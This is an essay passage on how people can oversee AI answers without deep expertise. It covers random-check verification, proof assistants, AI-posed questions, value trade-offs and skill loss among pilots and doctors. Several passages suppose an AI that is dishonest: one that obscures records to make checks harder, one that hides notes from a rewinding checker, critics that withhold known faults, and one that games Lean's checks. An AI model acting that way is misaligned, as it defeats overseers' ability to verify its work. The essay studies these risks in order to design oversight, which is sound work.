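A = [1  2]    B = [2  0]    C = [ 4  10]
    [3  4]        [1  5]        [10  21]
```

The last number in C should be 20, because 3 × 0 + 4 × 5 = 20, but the checker doesn't know that. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a random list of zeros and ones, called t. The next step is to multiply B by t and then A by the result, and separately to multiply C by t. If C is right, the two answers always agree. With this C, they agree for only two of the four possible lists:

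| t | B × t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | Pass |
| 0, 1 | 0, 5 | 10, 20 | 10, 21 | Fail |
| 1, 1 | 2, 6 | 14, 30 | 14, 31 | Fail |

A wrong product of any size fails the check at least half the time. If a number in C is wrong, changing only the coin toss for its column shifts the gap between the two answers, in that number's row, by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both outcomes of that toss.

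Each check uses a new set of tosses and at least halves the chance of missing an error. That chance is at most 1 in 32 after five checks and about one in a million after twenty. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while each check takes about three million.

With Freivalds' method, the checker doesn't need to know where mistakes tend to occur, and the AI gains nothing by sounding confident. The method works so well because at least half of the questions the checker might ask would reveal even a single wrong number.

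### Drawing requirements at random

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends this approach to people, who sometimes make mistakes when checking. In its main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before any conversation begins, the organiser writes a list of requirements. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and two sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. A conference with eight sessions and twelve pairs of sessions that share a speaker or room would have 20 requirements.

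In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries. For example, the requirement might be that two sessions with a speaker called Lee must not overlap. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the schedule fails whatever the AI replies, because the organiser compares the reply with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule after a single failure.

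A pass is much weaker evidence. If the schedule breaks only one of J requirements, a random draw finds it with probability 1/J. The organiser may also misread a record, so let c be the chance of carrying out a check correctly. A schedule with a conflict then fails each check with probability at least c/J. The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every pass by

1 / (1 − c/J)

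The organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 0.05, the score must reach 20. With 20 requirements and perfect checking, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.053. The score is 19.6 after 58 passes and 20.6 after 59, so the organiser needs 59.

This threshold limits false acceptances. If the schedule has exactly one conflict and the organiser makes no mistakes, each round has a 95% chance of multiplying the score by 1/0.95 and a 5% chance of reducing it to zero, so the average score stays at 1. At most one review in twenty can then reach a score of 20, because otherwise the average would be above 1. This limit holds even if the organiser decides along the way when to stop, as long as acceptance still requires a score of 20.

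Human mistakes do more damage on the other side, by leading the organiser to reject good schedules. The table assumes that the AI always responds adequately:

| Chance of carrying out a check correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 59 | about 94% |
| 0.9 | 66 | about 0.1% |

The last column is c raised to the power of the number of checks, so an organiser who is right nine times in ten gets 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.001. This is a worst case, in which every slip makes the organiser see a conflict that isn't there. Many real slips would be harmless, so the actual chance would probably be higher, though the organiser couldn't count on that.

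Domain knowledge can therefore matter again through c, which the paper models as rising with expertise and effort and falling as a person has to keep more in mind. Almost anyone can compare two times, but far fewer people can verify a step in a long proof. The AI could also make a check harder by giving accurate records in a confusing form, and c has to stay high enough even then. Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out these checks reliably enough.

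Small checks may help with this. The paper compares five of Freivalds' checks on 20-by-20 matrices with a single review in which a person multiplies the matrices directly. Under its assumed error rates, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% with the five checks and 6.2% with direct multiplication, because a person is more likely to make a mistake during the bigger task. This advantage almost disappears if direct multiplication puts half as much load on the reviewer as the paper assumes.

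### What the score leaves out

The method limits how often bad schedules get through, but a score of 20 does not mean that the schedule is 95% likely to be sound. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 schedules, of which 990 have one conflict and 10 have none. A perfect checker would accept about 48 of the bad schedules and all 10 good ones, so most of the accepted schedules would have a conflict. An organiser deciding how far to trust an accepted schedule also needs to know how often the AI gets schedules right.

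For a list this short, the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. That takes about a third of the work and gives a certain answer if the organiser makes no mistakes. Random draws are inefficient here because one conflict may break only one requirement, and they become more inefficient as the list grows. With 100 requirements and c at 0.9, the organiser would need 332 passes. Random checks save a lot of work only when a false claim fails a large share of the possible questions, as a wrong matrix product does.

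### Clarifying questions and follow-ups

The organiser might also ask, "Why did you put the panel straight after lunch?" Under the paper's rules, even a sensible answer doesn't change the evidence score. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it, and an AI system with a faulty schedule can explain the panel's timing as well as one with a sound schedule. The answer may still help the organiser decide what to look at next.

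A follow-up question about a suspicious entry is harder to evaluate. An experienced organiser may be good at spotting conflicts, but nobody can say how likely a hunch is to find one, especially if the AI's earlier replies have steered the conversation away from the problem.

The paper's solution is to mix hunches with random draws. Before each round, the organiser fixes the probability of drawing from the complete list, and the rest of the time asks whatever seems most useful. The guarantee depends only on the random draws. If that probability is one half, a faulty schedule still fails each round with probability at least c/(2J), even if every hunch is worthless. With 20 requirements and c at 0.999, the organiser would need 119 passes instead of 59, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would fall to about 89%. In return, the organiser can use any knowledge of conferences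 that might expose a conflict sooner.

The paper also reports a test without random checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to multiple-choice questions, and a weaker AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose what to challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the weaker model accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones unchanged. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

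One possible explanation is that the weaker model lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which describes the original experiments, likewise links the strong results in chemistry and physics to a verifier with enough knowledge to keep challenging claims over many rounds. No people took part, but this is what we would expect under premise 2 when a questioner has to choose every question.

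### Protocols that need few human judgments

People can check a schedule against records, but the quality of a legal contract depends on human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to verify an AI system's work on such tasks with very few human judgments. Debate can do this too, but it assumes the two AI systems are equally able and one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues use a single AI system that may be dishonest.

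Their main results apply to robust procedures, whose outcome stays the same if a small share of the judgments change. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether most of its 10,000 contracts meet a legal standard. A lawyer could judge any one of them but has no time to read them all. Suppose also that changing up to 500 of the judgments (5%) would not change the answer.

In one of the protocols, the AI works through the whole task and records a judgment for each contract. It then sends a short digital fingerprint of the full record, which would no longer match if the AI changed a judgment later. In a further exchange, the AI proves that its overall answer follows from the recorded judgments. Finally, software picks some judgments at random, and the lawyer says whether they are right.

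If the overall answer is false, more than 500 of the recorded judgments must be wrong. A random sample of 59 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. The calculation is the same as for the schedule with 20 requirements, but here the lawyer would still need to check only 59 judgments if the company had ten million contracts, as long as the answer remained robust at 5%.

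Guan and colleagues make such protocols more efficient by rewinding the AI system, which a checker can't do to a human witness. The checker saves the system's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one. The AI has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust one answer to fit the other. The method therefore doesn't need digital fingerprints, but it fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

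In one experiment, an image classifier replaced the human judge. It guessed which handwritten digit an image showed from only six of its pixels. The claim to be checked was that most of the classifier's guesses favoured a particular digit. As the total number of guesses grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of guesses the checker had to verify stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion.

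Guan and colleagues chose images for which the majority was fairly robust. They also point out that, for a simple majority, the checker could have sampled about as many guesses without the AI's help. The same is true of the lawyer and the 10,000 contracts. The protocols are needed for longer procedures, in which earlier judgments determine what to ask next.

Robustness is a demanding condition for oversight. "Most of these contracts meet the standard" can be robust, but "None of these contracts contains a ruinous clause" is not, because a single clause can make it false. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against occasional human error, but a dishonest AI could still succeed by falsifying only the few answers about one clause. If the outcome depends on every judgment being right, somebody has to check them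 all. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no protocol of this kind works for every procedure.

These protocols also reverse the roles in question-only oversight, because software chooses the questions and a person answers them. The lawyer still needs to know the law, and gets less practice from 59 contracts than from 10,000.

### Stating the right theorem

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It doesn't rely on random sampling or on trusting whoever wrote the proof, and it can check proofs that nobody could realistically read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, to prove a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Reading that code at one line a second would take a person more than sixteen months without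 a break.

But a proof assistant cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using an AI assistant to write Lean code about engineering methods, and explains that Lean's core "only checks proofs, not statements". The researchers therefore compared each formal statement with the original result themselves.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems get this translation wrong. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the originals. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, came from real errors.

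One of those errors shows how much a reader may need to know to spot it. According to the original statement, a set of matrices that all have inverses must contain the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The translation looked much the same, but Lean's library assigns an "inverse" of zero to any matrix that doesn't have one. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity. Three reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

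That translation was false, so Lean would never have accepted a proof of it. Other systems in the study produced statements that were true for trivial reasons. These are more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of one, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of the intended theorem.

Newer models translate much better. An AI judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but other AI agents reviewed the 54 and classified only 4 as translation errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks during training. Even a perfect translator would start from a theorem that a textbook had already stated.

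Choosing a useful statement can be hard even for specialists. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive, mathematicians considered how to state the theorem that Axiom later proved, which lists all the basic groups of a certain kind. Some suggested definitions were technically correct but gave little more than a group's size. One participant, Johan Commelin, said that even if AI did the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand."

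There is some evidence that people are good at this part. Testa's *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (2026) says that AI-written statements are more likely than human ones to miss their intended meaning, but that people tend to notice quickly. This judgment comes from experience with large projects, and it concerns people who know both the mathematics and Lean. Testa also warns that AI systems might exploit Lean's flexibility to get around the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises its non-specialist readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

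Software engineers had the same difficulty before AI systems wrote proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system. The developers had to revise the formal description many times before it matched what they wanted the software to do. An error in that description can be as dangerous as an error in the code.

### Who writes the requirements

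The organiser's list can leave out a requirement, as a badly stated theorem can. The example allows back-to-back sessions, so a schedule could pass every check while leaving Lee no time to walk between two buildings. Drawing more requirements from the list would not help, because the list doesn't include walking time. The engineer whose list of eight faults left out the ninth had the same problem.

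Still, some requirements describe a result that anyone can recognise. Without knowing how databases lose orders, the shop owner could require that every order confirmed by email appears in the new database after the migration. If the shop has 100,000 orders and the migration lost 20 of them, a randomly chosen order has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being missing. The owner would need to check about 15,000 orders to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one, while an engineer would start with the orders placed during the forty minutes of copying. But a simple program could compare all 100,000 confirmations with the database.

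The owner's check finds the missing orders only after the switch. To find the fault in a rehearsal, somebody would have to place new orders while the script was running, and they would need to suspect the problem already to think of doing that. The check would also miss a cancellation made during the copying if the new database still showed the order as active. Catching that takes another requirement, which the owner may not know is needed.

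For many claims, nobody could write a complete list. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes claims whose evidence is unavailable, as well as preferences, creative work and contested judgments, which have no agreed condition for being true. "No orders are missing" has a clear condition, but "This is the right time to migrate" depends on how the owner weighs costs, risks and plans for the shop. Even when a condition exists, comparing an answer with a record does not show that the record is correct.

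Premise 2 is therefore too broad. Where a suitable check exists, the person who asks the questions may need very little domain knowledge. The people who decide what has to be true still need expertise, as does anyone who must judge whether a particular requirement holds. Different people can do these jobs at different times. Someone who could never have invented Freivalds' method can use it today, and a shop could keep using a list that an engineer wrote years ago.

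Such a list is reliable only while the work stays the same. If the shop started selling gift cards, the old requirements about orders would not cover unspent balances. A migration could then erase every balance and pass every check, unless somebody still knew enough to add a new requirement.

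## Whether AI can ask the questions too

If people lack the knowledge to ask good questions, AI might supply the questions as well as the answers. For example, a shop owner who needed a new requirement for gift cards could ask an AI system to suggest one.

People would then have to decide whether to keep inventing questions themselves or let AI suggest questions and choose among them. Either way, somebody has to decide what matters, such as whether a lost order is worse than an hour offline. Mathematics is a good test case for inventing and choosing questions, because AI now answers so many mathematical questions that mathematicians are debating who should pose them.

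### Posing problems when proofs are cheap

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that if he proves another theorem, it won't be "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, according to Beijing Daily's *人工智能批量解题?* (2026).

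Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that even if human participation in research stops making much difference, mathematicians will still be needed "to formulate and prioritize questions". They concede that AI may eventually become better at this too, but then argue that mathematics is meant to expand human understanding. That is a reason to keep mathematicians, but it doesn't mean that their questions would catch an AI system's mistakes.

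On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Fields medalist Terence Tao (2026) warned in a post that AI is using up fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most of these teach nobody anything. He compares the shortage of good problems to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean.

A promising problem must be hard enough to teach something but easy enough to solve. Tao says that AI has flattened these differences in difficulty in many areas, and that no clear boundary separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't. AI companies make this worse by not disclosing their failures. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. On this account, people can get worse at posing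 problems without forgetting any mathematics, because they no longer find out which problems are hard.

In *AIM*, Colbrook (2026) announced a public list of open problems in applied mathematics, partly so that students and early-career researchers can shape the field by asking good questions.

Henry Cohn links questions to knowledge more strongly than Tao does. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he says that when people outside mathematics formulate a mathematical question, it probably isn't the one that would help them most, because they lack the understanding to work out what they need to know. This is the same claim as premise 2, though he bases it on experience and gives no data.

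In *Math after AI* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems is "bound to be disappointed". He doesn't argue for this at length, but Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that AI systems are already producing "beautiful new ideas".

Barak still wants people to stay involved, because nobody could quickly check whether AI was choosing good questions. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a use for number theory in war, but it later became the basis of public-key cryptography. If it can take decades to learn whether a question was valuable, a community of AIs doing research could pursue the wrong questions for a long time before anybody noticed.

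Whether AI can ask the questions also affects who gets credit. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a mathematician's contribution everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, and lists choosing the problem among the things that would be left. Under this rule, choosing the problem would no longer earn credit once standard AI tools could do it equally well.

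### Tests of AI-written questions

Most tests of AI in mathematics use problems that people have posed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tested AI systems on 68 open problems, states that it measures solving problems, not finding them.

A few projects have tried the harder task. An AI agent described in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) produced 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. Many were new to experts, who thought them worth researching. The paper still calls the problems "not so exciting" and notes that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture, though very few problems posed by people do.

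*PatternMiner* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model's reasoning with patterns found by small models trained on examples. Its developers gave it five problems from a well-known survey by the mathematician Richard Stanley, and it posed and proved new conjectures related to four of them. People chose the general area, and the system found specific questions within it.

Neither project compared AI's questions with human ones. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared AI and human ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-written ideas as more novel than ones written by human researchers. To see whether the AI ideas also led to better research, the team randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and could change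 experimental details but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
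| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, the final gaps could be due to chance.

The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. It may be better evidence about how well people judge ideas. Experts had clearly preferred the AI proposals, which turned out to be no better, and for most measures the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated. Participants in the Battleship experiments could recognise a good question, but they knew every possible arrangement of the ships, and nobody has a comparable list of possibilities for a research project.

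A newer model also differed from human researchers. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the general direction and references of each of 152 conference papers. They used checklists to compare its ideas with the original ones. The agent's best idea for each paper fully matched 42% of the items about the research problem, but only 16% of those about the gap in earlier work and 12% of those about the method. About 78% of its ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had received. In a sample of 20 that the researchers checked by hand, 17 of the AI ideas did this and none of the human ones.

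These figures measure resemblance, so an idea that no human had could still be better. The agent also had a head start on the research problem because it knew the general direction.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that human expertise remains essential, particularly for formulating problems. Its evidence is a data science competition in which teams could use any AI tools. The best AI system working alone would have come ninth out of 29 teams. But it had ten minutes for each challenge, while the teams had ten days for all 17, and the organisers had designed the challenges so that generic methods would do badly. We can't tell from the ranking how much of the difference came from formulating the problem.

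### Choosing among suggested questions

If AI can produce hundreds of questions, somebody has to pick the ones worth pursuing. Cai Yunfeng, a mathematician quoted by Beijing Daily, says AI can propose conjectures but may not be able to tell which problems deserve study.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked people recruited online to rate how interesting they found school competition problems, and asked 12 AI models to do the same. For problems written by people, the models' average ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.69 to 0.88. For problems written by AI, the best model's correlation was only 0.34, which was not statistically significant.

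People didn't find the AI-written problems dull. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, each of the three models' problems received an average rating between 59 and 63 out of 100. But the models couldn't predict which problems people would like, and an overseer who relied on AI to sort AI-written questions would need AI that could. Competition problems are a narrow test, though, and these models are now more than a year old.

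Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems professional mathematicians single out, using the main library for the proof assistant Lean. Each test compared two theorems from the same subfield, one that mathematicians had marked as a main result, put on a list or named, and one that they hadn't. A formula based on features such as the length of the statement and proof ranked the singled-out theorem higher in 78% to 83% of pairs. A language model that saw only the statements did so in 76% to 81%, and combining the two methods gave 81% to 87%.

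One of Gangloff's findings counts against premise 2. A formula fitted to all the subfields together did at least as well as separate formulas for each, so algebraists and probability theorists seem to value similar things, at least as measured by these features. Someone with good general mathematical taste might therefore be able to choose well outside their own field. But the formula relies partly on the proof, so it applies to questions that somebody has already answered. It also predicts what mathematicians have valued so far, which might not include the next good question.

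### Asking the user and criticising the answer

A mathematical conjecture is a task question, since it sets a problem to work on. An overseer also needs to ask probing questions, and omitting one can do more harm than posing a dull conjecture.

Some AI systems question the user before they answer. In *First Ask Then Answer*, Fu and Du (2025) instruct a model to act as an expert in the relevant field and ask for all the missing information at once. If someone asks how to manage their diabetes, for example, the model asks about recent blood tests, medication, diet and exercise. They report that this improved their combined measures of answer quality by about 40% over a basic prompt. Many of the lay people who consulted medical chatbots left out important facts, and this method might have helped them.

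Such questions fill gaps in what the AI knows about the user, whereas a probing question helps the user learn something about the AI's answer. An AI system planning the database migration might ask the owner how long the shop can be offline and when it is busiest. But if the system hasn't realised that the script will miss late orders, it has no reason to ask whether customers shop during the night.

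AI can also reveal that a question was badly worded. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that AI models proposed counterexamples to 70 randomly sampled conjectures, and examines whether these addressed what each conjecture's author had meant to ask. If a counterexample refutes only the wording, the author can use it to fix the question, as long as they notice that the one they meant to ask is still open.

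A separate AI critic is the obvious choice for finding faults in an answer. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them to find what is wrong with it. He writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that their objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct, and he then reads it critically himself.

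*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) makes this kind of criticism more formal. An AI reviewer lists its objections to a conjecture and gives a verdict that must follow from them: proceed, revise or stop. If it couldn't check enough to decide, it must say so and explain what is missing. A shop owner could have a second AI review the migration in a similar way, then put each objection to the first AI as a question without having to invent any questions.

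### Trusting the list of questions

Suppose the critic gives the owner ten sensible questions about the migration and none of them concerns late orders. The owner asks them all and gets true, reassuring answers. To rely on the result, the owner has to trust that the critic didn't leave out a question that would have exposed the fault. A second critic could check the list, but then the owner has to trust the second critic, and any further check that consists of AI-written questions raises the same doubt.

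People face a similar problem when they hire an engineer, and they usually accept the engineer's judgment without further checks. The engineer may have a reputation to protect, and other engineers with different training can give a second opinion. Supporters of AI-written questions can try to copy these safeguards by giving models rival incentives or using several independent models.

Independent models would help a great deal. If three critics each have a 20% chance of failing to mention late orders, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

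Now suppose that half of each critic's failures have a shared cause, such as a gap in the manuals that all three learned from. In 10% of cases they all fail together. In the other 90%, each fails independently one time in nine, which keeps each critic's total at 20%. The chance that all three miss the fault is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

Adding a hundred more critics couldn't bring this below 10%. These numbers are invented, but Idrissi warns that real models' errors are not independent.

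In their study of competition problems, Mishra and colleagues compared the spread of each model's ratings of how interesting the problems were with the spread of people's ratings. Lower scores mean a closer match. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, scored 21.2 and 21.9 separately and 20.6 when pooled, so combining them barely helped. A pool of three models from different developers scored 9.3, while the best of the three scored 12.4 alone. Ratings of interest are very different from missed faults, but these results suggest that an organisation should choose its critics from different developers.

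Rival incentives address a different failure, in which an AI knows about a fault but doesn't mention it. A developer could reward a critic for every real fault that the first AI and the other critics had missed. The critic would then have a reason to report any fault it knew about, but it still couldn't report one it hadn't noticed. Even the honest debaters in the science fiction experiments sometimes overlooked important evidence. Rewarding objections could also produce many weak ones, and somebody would have to work out which were real.

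An organisation could measure how often its critics miss faults by having an engineer plant some in old migration plans and count how many the critics find. Cooke's classical model similarly scores experts on questions with known answers. This test would show how thorough the critics generally are, but only for the kinds of fault the engineer thought to plant.

The regress ends when the owner relies on something other than another list of questions. For example, comparing every order confirmation with the new database would reveal missing orders, regardless of what the critics had overlooked. If no such check exists, someone who knows databases has to judge whether the list of questions is good enough.

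### Deciding what matters

Even if AI wrote and sorted all the questions, people might keep control by deciding what they want. This job seems to need the least domain knowledge. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says that mathematicians need to start asking about their field's goals and values.

But people have to notice that they are making a choice about values. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. Its definition of "importance" includes fame as well as practical impact, and a reader who saw only the ranking wouldn't know that fame counted.

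A choice of this kind can affect people's health. One challenge in the competition run by Luo and colleagues was to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted after going home, and the organisers scored the predictions with a measure called macro-F1. For each group of patients, those who return and those who don't, the score is:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

"Correct" is the number of patients the model rightly puts in that group. False alarms are patients it wrongly puts there, and misses are patients it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

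As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will have to come back. The hospital wants a nurse to phone everyone at risk, and an AI system has built two models that could choose whom to call:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Returning patients who get a call | 60 | 90 |
| Returning patients who don't get a call | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who get a call | 40 | 160 |
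| F1 for patients who return | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| F1 for patients who don't | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The AI system reports that it chose Model A for its higher macro-F1. This is true and sounds like a technical detail. But Model B would reach 30 more of the patients who will return, though this would require 120 unnecessary phone calls. The formula gives a missed patient and a wasted call the same weight in its denominator, and nobody at the hospital decided that they should count equally.

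A manager with no training in statistics could easily answer "Would you make four unnecessary calls to reach one more patient who needs help?" But to ask it, the manager would have to know that macro-F1 involves a trade-off between missed patients and wasted calls. So asking people what they want can also take domain knowledge.

The hospital could instruct the AI system to describe how every technical choice affects patients and staff. That would probably reveal many such trade-offs, but the manager would still depend on the system to recognise which technical choices were also choices about values.

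## Whether skill fades when AI gives the answers

A hospital manager who once studied statistics might remember to ask about the trade-off in macro-F1. After ten years of AI systems making all the statistical choices, the same manager might have forgotten. According to premise 3, people keep such knowledge by answering questions themselves, and according to premise 4, they lose this practice when AI answers.

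These premises are hard to test, because lost skill is only one reason why people do badly. Suppose an engineer who has worked with AI for a year reviews a migration plan and doesn't ask about late orders. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The engineer used to know about late orders but forgot through lack of use | The engineer caught similar faults a year ago and can't now, even with full concentration |
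| Never-skilling | The engineer never learned about late orders because AI did the migrations | Engineers who trained without AI catch the fault |
| Inattention | The engineer knows about late orders but was thinking about something else | The engineer finds the fault after a warning that there is one |
| Deference | The engineer had a doubt but assumed the AI was right | The engineer objects to the same plan when a trainee seems to have written it |

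A warning or a shorter shift might fix inattention, but people who have lost the knowledge or never gained it have to learn it.

### Automation before AI

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made much the same argument about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. But a skilled operator who only watches "may now be an inexperienced one". Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it by applying it and seeing whether it worked. She also argued that classroom teaching without practical exercises would not replace that experience.

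She also anticipated never-skilling. Former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day, and she expected later generations to lack their skills.

Inattention was a separate problem. She noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An overseer could likewise work through a list of required questions without taking in the answers.

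Some people are unwilling to give up practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

Her paper is mostly argument, but researchers had already measured skill loss in pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking that flying requires, such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

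Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, yet the pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and they did much worse at it. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error.

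The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five who didn't compare them strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did. Comparing altimeters is a bit like asking a probing question, and five pilots noticed a problem but didn't make the comparison that would have located it.

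The experiment doesn't show that the pilots had lost a skill, because nobody had tested them before they started using automation and there was no comparison group. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between them. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots' skills had faded because they had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating. But these pilots may just have been paying less attention during the test.

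One result also complicates premise 3. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than other pilots. The researchers suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, practice helps only when it resembles the problem that later occurs.

A clearer case of deskilling comes from accounting. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which inattention is unlikely to explain.

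### Colonoscopies with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

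Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0089), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Never-skilling can't explain the fall, because all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Deference can't explain it either, at least in the simple sense, because the doctors had no AI verdict to defer to. Deskilling is possible, but the doctors were still practising, and did 648 of these examinations without AI in the second period alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which is closer to inattention. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was helping.

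The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been seeing different kinds of patients or working faster. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as we would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck.

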